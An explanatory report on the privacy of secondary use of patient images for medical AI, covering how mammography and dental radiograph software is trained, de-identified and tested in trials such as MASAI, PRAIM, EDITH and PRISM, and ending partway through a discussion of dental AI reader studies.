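# Privacy and Secondary Use of Patient Data in AI Screening of Mammograms and Dental Radiographs

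## Mammograms, dental radiographs and secondary use

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a dental radiograph is an X-ray of the teeth or jaws. Clinics take both to care for the patient. In recent years, companies have built software that helps clinicians read these images. The software uses machine learning, which means that it finds patterns in many other patients' images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Using a patient's image for research, testing or developing a commercial product is called secondary use. It raises a privacy question because the patient came for a check-up, not to supply a company with data.

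### What the images show

In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a first screening mammogram between the ages of 50 and 53, and then every three years until they turn 71. According to the leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, which the NHS updated in October 2025, a specialist called a mammographer usually takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, while the machine squeezes the breast to hold it still. Other specialists check the X-rays for signs of cancers too small to see or feel. Of every 100 people screened, 96 need nothing further and 4 come back for more tests, which may include an ultrasound scan or a biopsy (a small sample of tissue). One of those 4 has cancer. Cancers found between a negative screen and the next appointment are called interval cancers. They are important for testing software because the earlier mammogram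 may show a sign that its readers missed.

A bitewing is a dental radiograph taken while the patient bites on a small tab. It shows the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth together, but rarely the roots. Dentists use it to find decay between teeth, as Cleveland Clinic's *Dental X-rays* explains. A periapical radiograph shows one or two whole teeth from crown to root tip, with the bone around them. For a panoramic radiograph, a machine rotates around the head and captures all the teeth and both jaws in one image. On all three types, metal fillings appear white, air black, and teeth and soft tissue in shades of grey, according to the patient encyclopedia MedlinePlus.

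A dentist or trained member of staff takes dental radiographs in the practice itself. The American Dental Association's *X-Rays/Radiographs*, updated in March 2026, advises that no single interval between X-rays suits everyone, and that dentists should examine the patient first, then decide whether an X-ray would help based on age, oral health, symptoms and risk of disease. Two patients of the same age at the same practice may therefore have very different series of images.

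### One programme, many practices

The NHS organises breast screening in England centrally. It uses its own records to find and invite women, keeps their mammograms for at least eight years, and reviews earlier results when a woman develops cancer between screens. A national service checks the quality of local units. Researchers who want screening data need approval from a single committee, according to NHS England's programme overview, *Breast screening*.

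This makes it possible to build very large collections in which the outcome is known. The main British one is the OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database, which began with two screening centres in 2011 and had grown to thirteen by 2025, according to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026). In *Enabling AI research, development and validation using the OPTIMAM mammography imaging database*, Ward, Warren and colleagues (2023) counted 6,441,765 mammograms from 426,629 cases, of which 17,986 cases were malignant. That is about 4 per cent, compared with the 1 in 100 that a round of screening finds. The difference is largely deliberate. At the first two centres, the collectors included every woman with a diagnosed cancer but, for most years, only a quarter of the women without one, according to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* (2023). They also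 attached clinical and pathology records from the national screening system, so a developer can see both the mammogram and the later biopsy result.

Private practices and institutions hold dental radiographs, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Oral Diseases* (2022) lists a shortage of data sets as a common drawback of studies in the field. In the United States, the American Dental Association treats radiographs as part of the dentist's clinical records and as the dentist's property, subject to state law, so a developer has to approach each practice owner separately. In the European Union, the European Health Data Space regulation exempts microenterprises from the duty to supply data for secondary use unless a member state decides otherwise, and this exemption could cover many small dental practices. Outcomes are also harder to obtain for dental radiographs than for mammograms.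 A laboratory does not normally confirm a suspected cavity, so the "right answer" for a dental radiograph is often the opinion of dentists who looked at the same image.

### How a model learns to read an image

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. A model is a long calculation that turns this grid into an answer using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less arbitrary, so the answers are useless.

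Developers train a model on images that are already labelled. A label might be "cancer" or "no cancer" for a whole mammogram, or an outline drawn around a patch of decay on a dental radiograph. The training program runs each image through the model and calculates a loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice is the logarithmic loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For an image that shows cancer, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives cancer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers hold some images back for testing, because a model can score well on its training images by fitting details peculiar to them.

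The calculation does not need patients' names, but it does need many images, each with a label that somebody has to supply. *Federated Learning in Dentistry* (2022) reports that labelling often limits the size of dental data sets, since marking where a lesion lies takes longer than sorting whole images into classes. X-ray machines, settings and patient populations also differ from clinic to clinic, and *The Image Behind the Algorithm* (2026) argues that a robust dental model must be trained on images that reflect those differences. A developer with ten thousand images from one practice may therefore still want a few hundred from another.

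The output depends on the product. Transpara, a widely studied tool for mammograms, was trained on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. According to a summary of its US clearance reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, it marks suspicious spots, scores each region from 0 to 100, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. The developer calibrated the examination score so that about a tenth of mammograms receive each value. A score of 10 therefore does not mean that a woman probably has cancer. If 1 in 100 screened women has cancer and 10 in 100 score 10, at most about 1 in 10 of those who score 10 have cancer, even if the tool gives that score to every woman with cancer.

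Dental tools more often mark their findings on the image. Overjet Caries Assist detects decay on bitewing and periapical radiographs and outlines it for the dentist, according to clearance documents from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. Another product, Better Diagnostics Caries Assist, takes ordinary image files from the practice's management software, processes them on remote servers and returns boxes around suspected decay, according to Innolitics. A tool designed this way sends a copy of the radiograph outside the practice even when the only aim is to treat the patient. Running the image through a finished model does not by itself change the model, so keeping the copy to train the next version is a separate use, though the patient would notice no difference.

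### Primary and secondary use

Developers of breast and dental AI tools both want large numbers of images that clinics have already taken for another reason. Copying a digital image costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. The benefits go mostly to later patients and the company, while any loss of privacy falls on the person in the image. This is true whether the image came from a national programme or a two-chair dental practice, so both sectors face the same question about secondary use, although different people would answer it in each.

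Primary use of a patient's image is for that patient's own care, and secondary use is anything else. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for patients and staff, draws the same distinction. It describes training a system as "a purpose beyond your individual care" because the data serves the care of many others in the future. One image can be put to five uses.

| Use of the image | Example | Kind of use |
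|---|---|---|
| Reading it for the patient | Software marks a shadow and the dentist checks the tooth | Primary |
| Auditing the tool | A screening unit compares last year's scores with later diagnoses | Secondary, though some audits also serve the patient |
| Academic research | A university studies which cancers are hardest to see | Secondary |
| Training a commercial product | A developer adds the image to its training collection | Secondary |
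| Reviewing an insurance claim | An insurer's dentist looks at the radiograph before paying for a crown | Secondary in the plain sense, primary in European law |

The last row is the oddest because the European Union counts relevant "reimbursement services" as part of primary use, even though payment is not treatment. This is presumably because the two are hard to separate in practice. But the regulation forbids users who obtain data through its new access system from using it to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. Under the American Dental Association's guidelines, insurers that review images should not refuse payment based on images alone, and should permanently delete electronic copies within 30 days of settling the claim.

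The line between primary and secondary use is unclear in audit. Checking a tool's scores across thousands of women is secondary use, and European law lists the testing and evaluation of algorithms as such. But when the NHS reviews the earlier mammogram of a woman with an interval cancer, she can ask to see the result, so the review serves her as well as the screening programme.

Training a model on a woman's mammogram fails NHS England's test, which is whether the data is "directly" used for the person's own care. A developer might argue that training is a slow kind of primary use, because she will return for another mammogram in three years and a model that learned from her image may by then be better at reading the new one. But her own image adds next to nothing to that improvement, almost all of which comes from other people's images.

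The European regulation counts both "development and innovation activities for products or services" and the training of algorithms as scientific research, provided the work contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. The test is the purpose of the work, so a company can meet it. Many patients might not expect the law to treat research and product development so similarly.

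People who agree on where primary use ends still disagree about how the data may be used afterwards. David Larson and colleagues at Stanford University, whose framework appears in RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020), argue that the original purpose of the data "is fulfilled" once the patient has received care. In their view, nobody then owns the data in the traditional sense, and clinics should share de-identified images to benefit future patients. They would not require individual consent or necessarily offer an opt-out, but they would bar clinics from selling the data for profit and recipients from trying to identify anyone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (2023), a survey of dentists and final-year students, sets a narrower duty: dentists should use the data they collect only to improve their patients' health and the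 dental practice. A better decay detector might improve a practice that buys it, but improving the practice could equally mean improving only how the dentist works, which would exclude a company's product.

### Files, archives and grades of identity

Screening units store mammograms in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the image and a long list of labelled fields, including the patient's name, identity number and date of birth, the date of the examination, the doctors involved and the machine. These fields keep the image linked to the right patient as it moves from the X-ray machine to the reader's screen. An image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system), stores the files and retrieves them on request. Dentistry has been slower to adopt both DICOM and PACS. *Cone beam computed tomography in implant dentistry* (2018) found PACS mostly in hospitals,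 larger dental clinics and academic centres, although newer dental X-ray machines largely support DICOM. Elsewhere, a radiograph may be an ordinary image file, with the patient's details in the practice software.

Anyone who wants to send images to a developer normally makes an altered copy and leaves the original in the archive. The standard's 2026 edition, DICOM (2026), lists the fields that the software must handle. The software may delete a field, blank it or insert a dummy value, and an age can replace a date of birth. The copy can also contain the original values in encrypted form, so that an authorised person can recover the patient's identity. Clearing the fields does not remove a name that the machine has printed into the image itself, and according to the standard, following its list "does not guarantee" the removal of all identifying information.

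The data falls into one of three grades. Identified data carries the patient's name or another direct identifier. Pseudonymised data has a code in place of the name, and someone holds a key that links the code to the person. De-identified data has had enough detail removed or altered that re-identification is judged unlikely, though the legal tests differ by country. For example, a mammogram labelled with a woman's name is identified. If it is labelled "case 4471" instead and the hospital keeps a locked list matching case numbers to names, it is pseudonymised. If the hospital destroys the list and removes dates and places that could identify her, it may count as de-identified.

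Managers of a screening collection have a strong reason to keep it at the middle grade, because an interval cancer may appear two years after the mammogram and somebody must be able to attach the diagnosis to the right image. OPTIMAM's managers continuously add new images and clinical data for the same women, which they could not do if every link to those women had been removed.

Writers do not always separate "de-identified" from "pseudonymised". OPTIMAM's images are all described as "de-identified", yet *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) mentions that some fields are pseudonymised so that radiologists can annotate the images. For a national collection of chest scans from COVID-19 patients, NHS England writes that staff de-identify the clinical data before upload so that users see only pseudonymised data. Asking who holds a key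 that can re-identify patients, and what other data the recipient holds, is safer than relying on the label. NHS England gives the example of a local area, a rare disease and a very young age, which together may identify a child, particularly one who has been in the news. It tells staff to treat such a record as personal data even after the name, address and phone number have been removed.

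## How AI for mammograms is tested and used in screening

Testing an AI tool for mammograms requires each woman's later diagnosis, because the image alone cannot confirm whether she had cancer. Tests range from a few hours of computing on stored files to trials with hundreds of thousands of women.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, call back 197 women for more tests, of whom 48 have cancer and 149 do not. The other 12 women with cancer get a normal result, and their cancers are found later. Five measures describe this round of screening.

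| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom screening picks up | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get a clear result | 9,791 of 9,940, or 98.5% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women who come back for tests | 197 of 10,000, or about 2% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 48 of 197, or 24% |
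| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.8 |

Any one of these measures can mislead by itself. Software that gave every woman a clear result would be right 99.4 per cent of the time but would find no cancers. Software that recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity. Because cancer is rare among screened women, small changes in specificity have large effects. If specificity fell by one percentage point, about 100 more healthy women in every 10,000 screened would be recalled for tests, and the PPV would drop from 24 to 16 per cent.

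The measures also become available at different times. A clinic knows its recall rate almost at once and its number of false alarms within a few months. Missed cancers take longer to count, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), because nobody can identify the 12 women in the example until their cancers appear.

AI tools usually produce a score, so their sensitivity depends on the threshold chosen for acting on it. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

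### Tests on stored images

Developers first test a model on images held back from their own collection, known as an internal test set. A good result shows that the model can handle images it was not trained on, but not that it will work elsewhere, since the test images come from the same clinics and machines. Developers also have to keep all of a woman's mammograms in either the training set or the test set, because a model may retain something about a patient from the images it was trained on.

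An external test set comes from clinics that supplied no training data. The registry entry for a British study, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), calls for diverse women, several screening sites and data with the same mix of cases as real screening. Researchers have run several external tests in Norway. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, three commercial models reached AUCs of 0.921 to 0.928 on Norwegian screening data, while a model trained on Norwegian data reached 0.925. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, but it suggests that training on the local population brought little benefit there. External tests do not include the radiologist, who may ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one.

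In a reader study, radiologists read the same set of past mammograms with and without the software. Each radiologist would have to read 10,000 ordinary screening examinations to see 60 cancers, so the organisers include a higher proportion of cancers. If they use the 60 women with cancer and only 140 without, radiologists with the same sensitivity and specificity recall 48 women with cancer and about 2 without. The PPV rises from 24 to 96 per cent only because cancer is more common in the sample.

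Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the proportion of cancers in the test set, but radiologists may read differently when they expect cancer in every third case and no patient is awaiting a result. A set full of large, obvious tumours also makes every reader look accurate. A reader study can therefore show whether the software helps radiologists under artificial conditions, but it is a poor guide to how many women a real programme would recall.

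A retrospective simulation uses the ordinary mix of screening examinations to estimate what would have happened under different rules. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian simulation with 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. If radiologists had read only the examinations with high AI scores, human reading would have fallen by about 70 per cent, and the programme would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening found. In the example of 10,000 women, that is about one cancer.

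The simulation assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions about the remaining examinations, but they might have decided differently if they knew that software had removed the easy ones. It also cannot fully measure how well the software detects cancers that the radiologists overlooked, because those women had no biopsy at the time and a cancer is counted only if it was diagnosed later.

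### Prospective studies and PRAIM

In a prospective study, clinics run the software on mammograms as they come in, and its output can affect the women's care. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in Sweden. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the AI score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. Adding the software gave better results than two radiologists alone. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare the readers on the same images.

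Germany's PRAIM study is much larger. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023, using AI for 260,739 of them. The software labelled examinations that looked clearly normal and alerted radiologists when they had cleared an examination it scored as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so the share of recalled women who had cancer (the PPV of recall) rose from 14.9 to 17.9 per cent.

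PRAIM shows that the software can work in an ordinary national programme with many radiologists. But the radiologists chose when to use it, and their choices may have depended on the woman being screened. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but only for differences they measured. The published results also don't include interval cancers, so they cannot show how many cancers each method missed.

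### MASAI and its interval cancers

Random assignment deals with the problem of choice. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the examinations that the Transpara software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

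The researchers published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Recall rates were 2.2 per cent with AI and 2.0 per cent without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later figures, in which detection was 29 per cent higher with AI and reading work was 44 per cent lower. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

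| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the target narrowly, since the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18 per cent. The press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, overstated the result by announcing that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The difference was about 11 women out of more than 100,000, and chance could easily explain it.

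The table also shows that screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screens (interval cancers). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become interval cancers during the two years or so of follow-up. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. Sensitivity does not distinguish between these two groups, because each extra cancer adds to both the number found and the total. Even with as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would have had a higher sensitivity, about 78 per cent.

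The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is only partly reassuring, since a slow-growing cancer that never needed treatment could also be small. Among the interval cancers, Gommers and colleagues counted 43 of the generally more aggressive types (those other than "luminal A") with AI and 59 without. They also counted 38 larger or more advanced interval cancers with AI and 48 without. They present these counts as descriptive, and only further rounds of screening can show whether the pattern holds.

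### EDITH and PRISM

The British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has just started. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans for five AI platforms at 30 sites from April 2025. In November 2025, the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), still listed it as not yet recruiting. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026.

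Researchers plan to include 660,000 women in the EDITH trial, which assigns them to three groups, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). In the first group, two experts read the mammograms in the usual way. In the second, the AI looks for cancers after a human expert has finished. In the third, the AI assesses the mammograms first, then one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood. The main outcomes are the detection rate and recall rate, according to the University of Warwick's web page for the trial, *EDITH*. Researchers will follow the women for another four years to count later cancers, so complete interval cancer figures are unlikely before the 2030s.

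The large American trial is PRISM (Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography). The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US research funder, gave it $16 million. According to UCLA Radiology, the trial plans to include about 400,000 mammograms, mostly tomosynthesis, over two years at six medical centres, with Transpara as the only AI tool. The trial summary *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* lists all six centres as recruiting in 2026. PRISM has not yet reported results.

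Unlike MASAI, PRISM randomises each examination rather than each woman. A computer assigns the examination to AI or no AI shortly after the X-ray, so a woman who returns in the second year may switch groups. Each radiologist reads many mammograms with and without AI, which lets researchers see whether radiologists change as they get used to the software. The design is less suited to measuring how years of AI-supported screening affect an individual woman. But the trial fills an important gap, because American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, and a result from Swedish double reading may not apply to them.

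### How screening services use the software

The most common use of AI in European research is triage, where the AI score determines how many people read an examination. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced it into routine screening in 2021. Its early results match figures cited by the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel: 17 per cent more cancers found, 32 per cent fewer false positives and 34 per cent less reading. These figures compare periods before and after the change, so other changes during that time could have contributed. Radiologists in PRAIM used the German software, which combines triage with a safety net, in their ordinary screening work.

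AI can also act as an independent reader in place of one of the two radiologists. Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, where ScreenTrustCAD took place, adopted this arrangement in 2023. A radiologist still reads every mammogram there, but women get a second human opinion only if the radiologist and the AI disagree.

Decision support leaves the number of readers unchanged. The software marks suspicious areas and shows a score, and the radiologist decides how to act on them. AI is usually used this way in the United States, where clinics can buy FDA-cleared tools without waiting for a national programme to approve them. It may not save much time, since a radiologist still has to read every mammogram, and radiologists may rely on the software too much or too little. PRISM's researchers are surveying radiologists about this.

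A risk score picks out women whose mammogram looks clear but who may still have a cancer or soon develop one. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a 2024 paper on the ScreenTrustMRI trial in Sweden, reports that about 30 per cent of cancers in screened women are interval cancers. The trial used AI scores to choose women for an additional MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that high-risk women who had the scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". Women who accept a scan may differ from those who do not, so such figures may overstate the effect of offering one. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial of MRI for women with very dense breasts, interval cancers fell by more than 80 per cent among women who had the scan but by 50 per cent among all those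 invited. These risk scores are still mostly a subject of research.

Britain has not adopted any of these roles for routine national screening. The researchers will give EDITH's results to the government and the breast screening services, which will then decide.

Regulators require less evidence than a national screening programme might want. The US rule for software that both detects and characterises disease, 21 CFR 892.2090, requires developers to test the software on its own and to assess whether it improves readers' performance. The test set must include enough cases from important patient groups and image types to estimate performance separately for each. In the European Union, developers need a clinical evaluation before they can put the CE mark on a product, and must keep collecting safety and performance data after sale. Neither the US nor the EU generally requires a randomised trial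 before sale.

Monitoring after deployment matters partly because the software changes. In the Norwegian comparison of model versions, version 1.7 of one tool gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. The shares for interval cancers hardly differed, at 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. Under a rule like MASAI's, where only examinations scoring 10 go to a second radiologist, an update of this size would halve the share of screen-detected cancers that get a single reading. This update looks like an improvement, but a clinic could have known that only by checking old examinations or following up new ones. Monitoring cannot easily show what would have happened without the software, because there is no longer a comparison group.

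### Whether the evidence is sufficient

The case for waiting begins with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older technology that reached American clinics in the late 1990s after promising experiments. By 2016, more than 90 per cent of US imaging centres used it, according to UCLA Radiology, although large studies had found that it raised recall rates and reduced accuracy. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography* also links CAD tools to patient harm and extra cost. Hannah Milch, a radiologist who helps lead PRISM, wants the evidence this time before insurers pay for AI and doctors tell patients that it helps.

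MASAI alone may not meet that standard. In early 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It tested one product in one country over one round of screening. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent.

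Supporters of adoption answer that ordinary screening has serious failings of its own. Double reading in Germany found only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, and many programmes are short of radiologists. A trial large enough to measure deaths would take many years, and developers would have replaced the software several times by then. The results from MASAI, PRAIM and Denmark are all in the same direction, although the products and procedures differed. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider using AI in practice. On the shortage, the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that the tool will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

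CAD seems a less relevant precedent for triage in Europe than for decision support in America. Recalls rose after CAD was introduced, but MASAI and PRAIM, which tested AI in working screening programmes, found no rise of more than a fraction of a percentage point. A programme has reasonable grounds to introduce triage and monitor it if it already uses double reading, has patients and machines similar to those in the studies, and keeps a human reader for every mammogram. PRISM will provide the comparable evidence for single reading in the United States. None of these results supports letting software clear mammograms that no human has read.

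### Why testing reuses patients' images

Almost all of this evidence depends on secondary use of patient data. In EDITH, using AI to help read a woman's mammogram is part of her care, but collecting her result to compare the groups is research. Under the trial's rules, a woman who has registered for England's National Data Opt-out still enters one of the three groups, and AI may still help to read her images, but the researchers do not collect her data for the results. If she does not want AI to help read her mammogram, she has to tell the screening centre.

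Testing also creates new copies of patient data. In the EDITH study, the company CIMAR receives confidential patient information so that the AI can read mammograms in CIMAR's cloud system, and must delete the information within 30 days. The researchers keep the study data for twenty years and may share anonymised images with other researchers who apply. They do not ask each woman for consent. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent body that advises on such uses of patient information, supported the study's application.

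Measuring a tool's sensitivity precisely requires many women's records because few screened women have cancer. If a tool finds 48 of 60 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish it from a tool with 73 per cent sensitivity. With 400 cancers, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, but a hospital would need to screen nearly 67,000 women to find that many at a rate of 60 per 10,000. To get the same precision for an ethnic group that makes up 5 per cent of those women, it would need the records of about 1.3 million women.

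Interval cancers are rarer still. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who were diagnosed with interval cancer between 2013 and 2017. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about 240,000 screenings would produce that many cases. In about a fifth of the 429 cases, the earlier mammogram showed at least a minimal sign of the cancer, and the Transpara software located it correctly and gave it the highest risk score. One of the study's four authors worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which develops Transpara. When the women were screened, nobody could have told them which company's software would later process their images.

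Checking that a tool is fair may require more personal data than checking that it works on average. MASAI has no results by ethnicity because its researchers did not record it. EDITH will collect ethnicity, postcode and socio-economic status. These details should show whether the software works less well for some women than others, but they also make each record more revealing. But extra data does not always help. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis study, adding women's earlier scans did not significantly change the AUC, so a hospital could reasonably ask why a developer needs them for a similar test.

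Unlike training, testing need not change the model. If a developer later trains the model on a test image, that image can no longer test it fairly, because the correct answer was used in training. A hospital therefore has a scientific reason, as well as a privacy one, to allow its images to be used for testing but not for training. Some developers turn to commercial image collections for training images.

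## How AI for dental radiographs is tested and used in dental practices

Dental researchers rarely have a biopsy result or later diagnosis to test software against. They usually compare its results with the opinions of a few dentists, which limits what their accuracy figures can show.

### What the tools mark

Dental AI tools mainly mark three problems. Decay (caries) shows as a dark patch in the enamel or the softer dentin beneath it. Bone loss around the teeth is a sign of gum disease. A dark area around the tip of a root (a periapical radiolucency) can mean that infection has spread from the tooth into the bone. Some products also mark tartar, or fillings and crowns whose edges fit badly.

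FDA documents from March 2023 describe how Overjet Caries Assist outlines suspected decay on radiographs. The software resizes the radiograph and checks whether it is a bitewing or a periapical, the only types it processes. It then identifies which teeth are present, uses three models together to outline suspected decay, and assigns each outline to a tooth. If someone has loaded the radiograph the wrong way round, the tooth numbers will be wrong. Overjet also trained the software not to mark decay where teeth overlap heavily, because false alarms are common there, so a dentist cannot assume that unmarked teeth in these areas are sound.

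Overjet's software connects to the practice's image archive or record system, which automatically sends the company each image and its metadata (the details stored with it). The result appears in a web browser, where the dentist can hide, edit or add outlines. An outline corrected by the dentist is also the kind of label developers need for training, so ordinary use of the tool can produce training material.

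### Who decides the correct answer

Every accuracy test needs a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. A dentist can confirm decay by opening the tooth, but cannot drill into apparently healthy teeth just to check them. Developers therefore ask several dentists to label the same images. For Overjet's 2023 tests, three dentists labelled each radiograph and an oral radiologist settled their disagreements. For Pearl's panoramic product, at least three of four dentists had to agree, according to Innolitics. Academic researchers sometimes use fewer people. In *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module*, the "gold standard" for testing students was the consensus of an experienced radiology teacher and an intern.

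Suppose a test contains 1,000 tooth surfaces, of which 100 are decayed. The panel of dentists misses 20 of these and wrongly labels 9 healthy surfaces as decayed, so its reference standard counts 89 surfaces as decayed. Now suppose a perfect tool marks exactly the 100 surfaces that are really decayed.

| | Panel says decayed | Panel says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tool marks decay | 80 | 20 |
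| Perfect tool marks nothing | 9 | 891 |

The perfect tool's measured sensitivity is 80 out of 89, or 90 per cent, and 20 of its correct marks count as false alarms. A tool that copied all the panel's marks, including the mistakes, would have a measured sensitivity of 100 per cent even though it missed a fifth of the decay.

The rule for combining dentists' opinions also affects which surfaces are counted as decayed. If four dentists each spot 65 per cent of decayed surfaces, and their mistakes are independent, at least three will agree on only 56 per cent of those surfaces, while at least one will spot nearly 99 per cent. The gap is smaller in practice because real dentists tend to miss the same faint patches, but a strict rule that requires several dentists to agree still leaves out the difficult cases.

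Dentists can also agree that a tooth is decayed but outline the decay differently. According to Innolitics, for one Pearl decay tool, the developer counted outlines as agreeing if their Jaccard index, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, was at least 0.4. Two outlines of equal size reach 0.4 when about 57 per cent of each overlaps the other.

A three-dimensional scan gives a more independent check for lesions at the root tip. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, a 2025 trial, Pul, Tichy and colleagues used cone-beam CT scans to check 50 panoramic radiographs. Dentists found fewer than half of the lesions shown on the scans, with or without AI. Across earlier studies of AI alone, most of which used expert labels, the combined sensitivity was 94 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable, because those studies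 tested software rather than dentists. But dentists find roughly 25 to 30 per cent more lesions on cone-beam CT scans than on flat radiographs, so a panel that sees only the flat image will leave many of those additional lesions out of the reference standard.

Even this check has limits. The two experts who read the scans agreed on 90.2 per cent of their assessments and had to discuss the rest. By the measure Pul and colleagues give, each scan used about thirteen times as much radiation as a panoramic radiograph, so researchers have to rely on patients who already needed both kinds of image, and who probably have more disease than average.

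Dentists can also agree more often without becoming more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education*, a review of teaching and assessment, describes a study in which Second Opinion did not significantly improve dental instructors' diagnoses but did make the instructors unanimous more often. If dentists label test images with AI marks already on the screen, their labels may look more reliable than they are, and the software may look more accurate than it is.

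### The studies behind US clearances

The FDA cleared Pearl's Second Opinion in March 2022 and Overjet Caries Assist that May, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. To get 510(k) clearance, a developer has to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not that patients end up with healthier teeth.

Overjet's main evidence comes from reader studies. The figures for the first version come from Innolitics' *Overjet Caries Assist*, and those for the 2023 version from the FDA.

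| Overjet product | Readers and images | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, bitewings | 13 dentists, 352 images | 57.9%, 76.2% | 99.3%, 98.4% |
| 2023 version, bitewings | 14 dentists, 330 images | 64.6%, 78.5% | 99.0%, 98.6% |
| 2023 version, periapicals | 14 dentists, 330 images | 65.6%, 79.0% | 98.0%, 97.6% |

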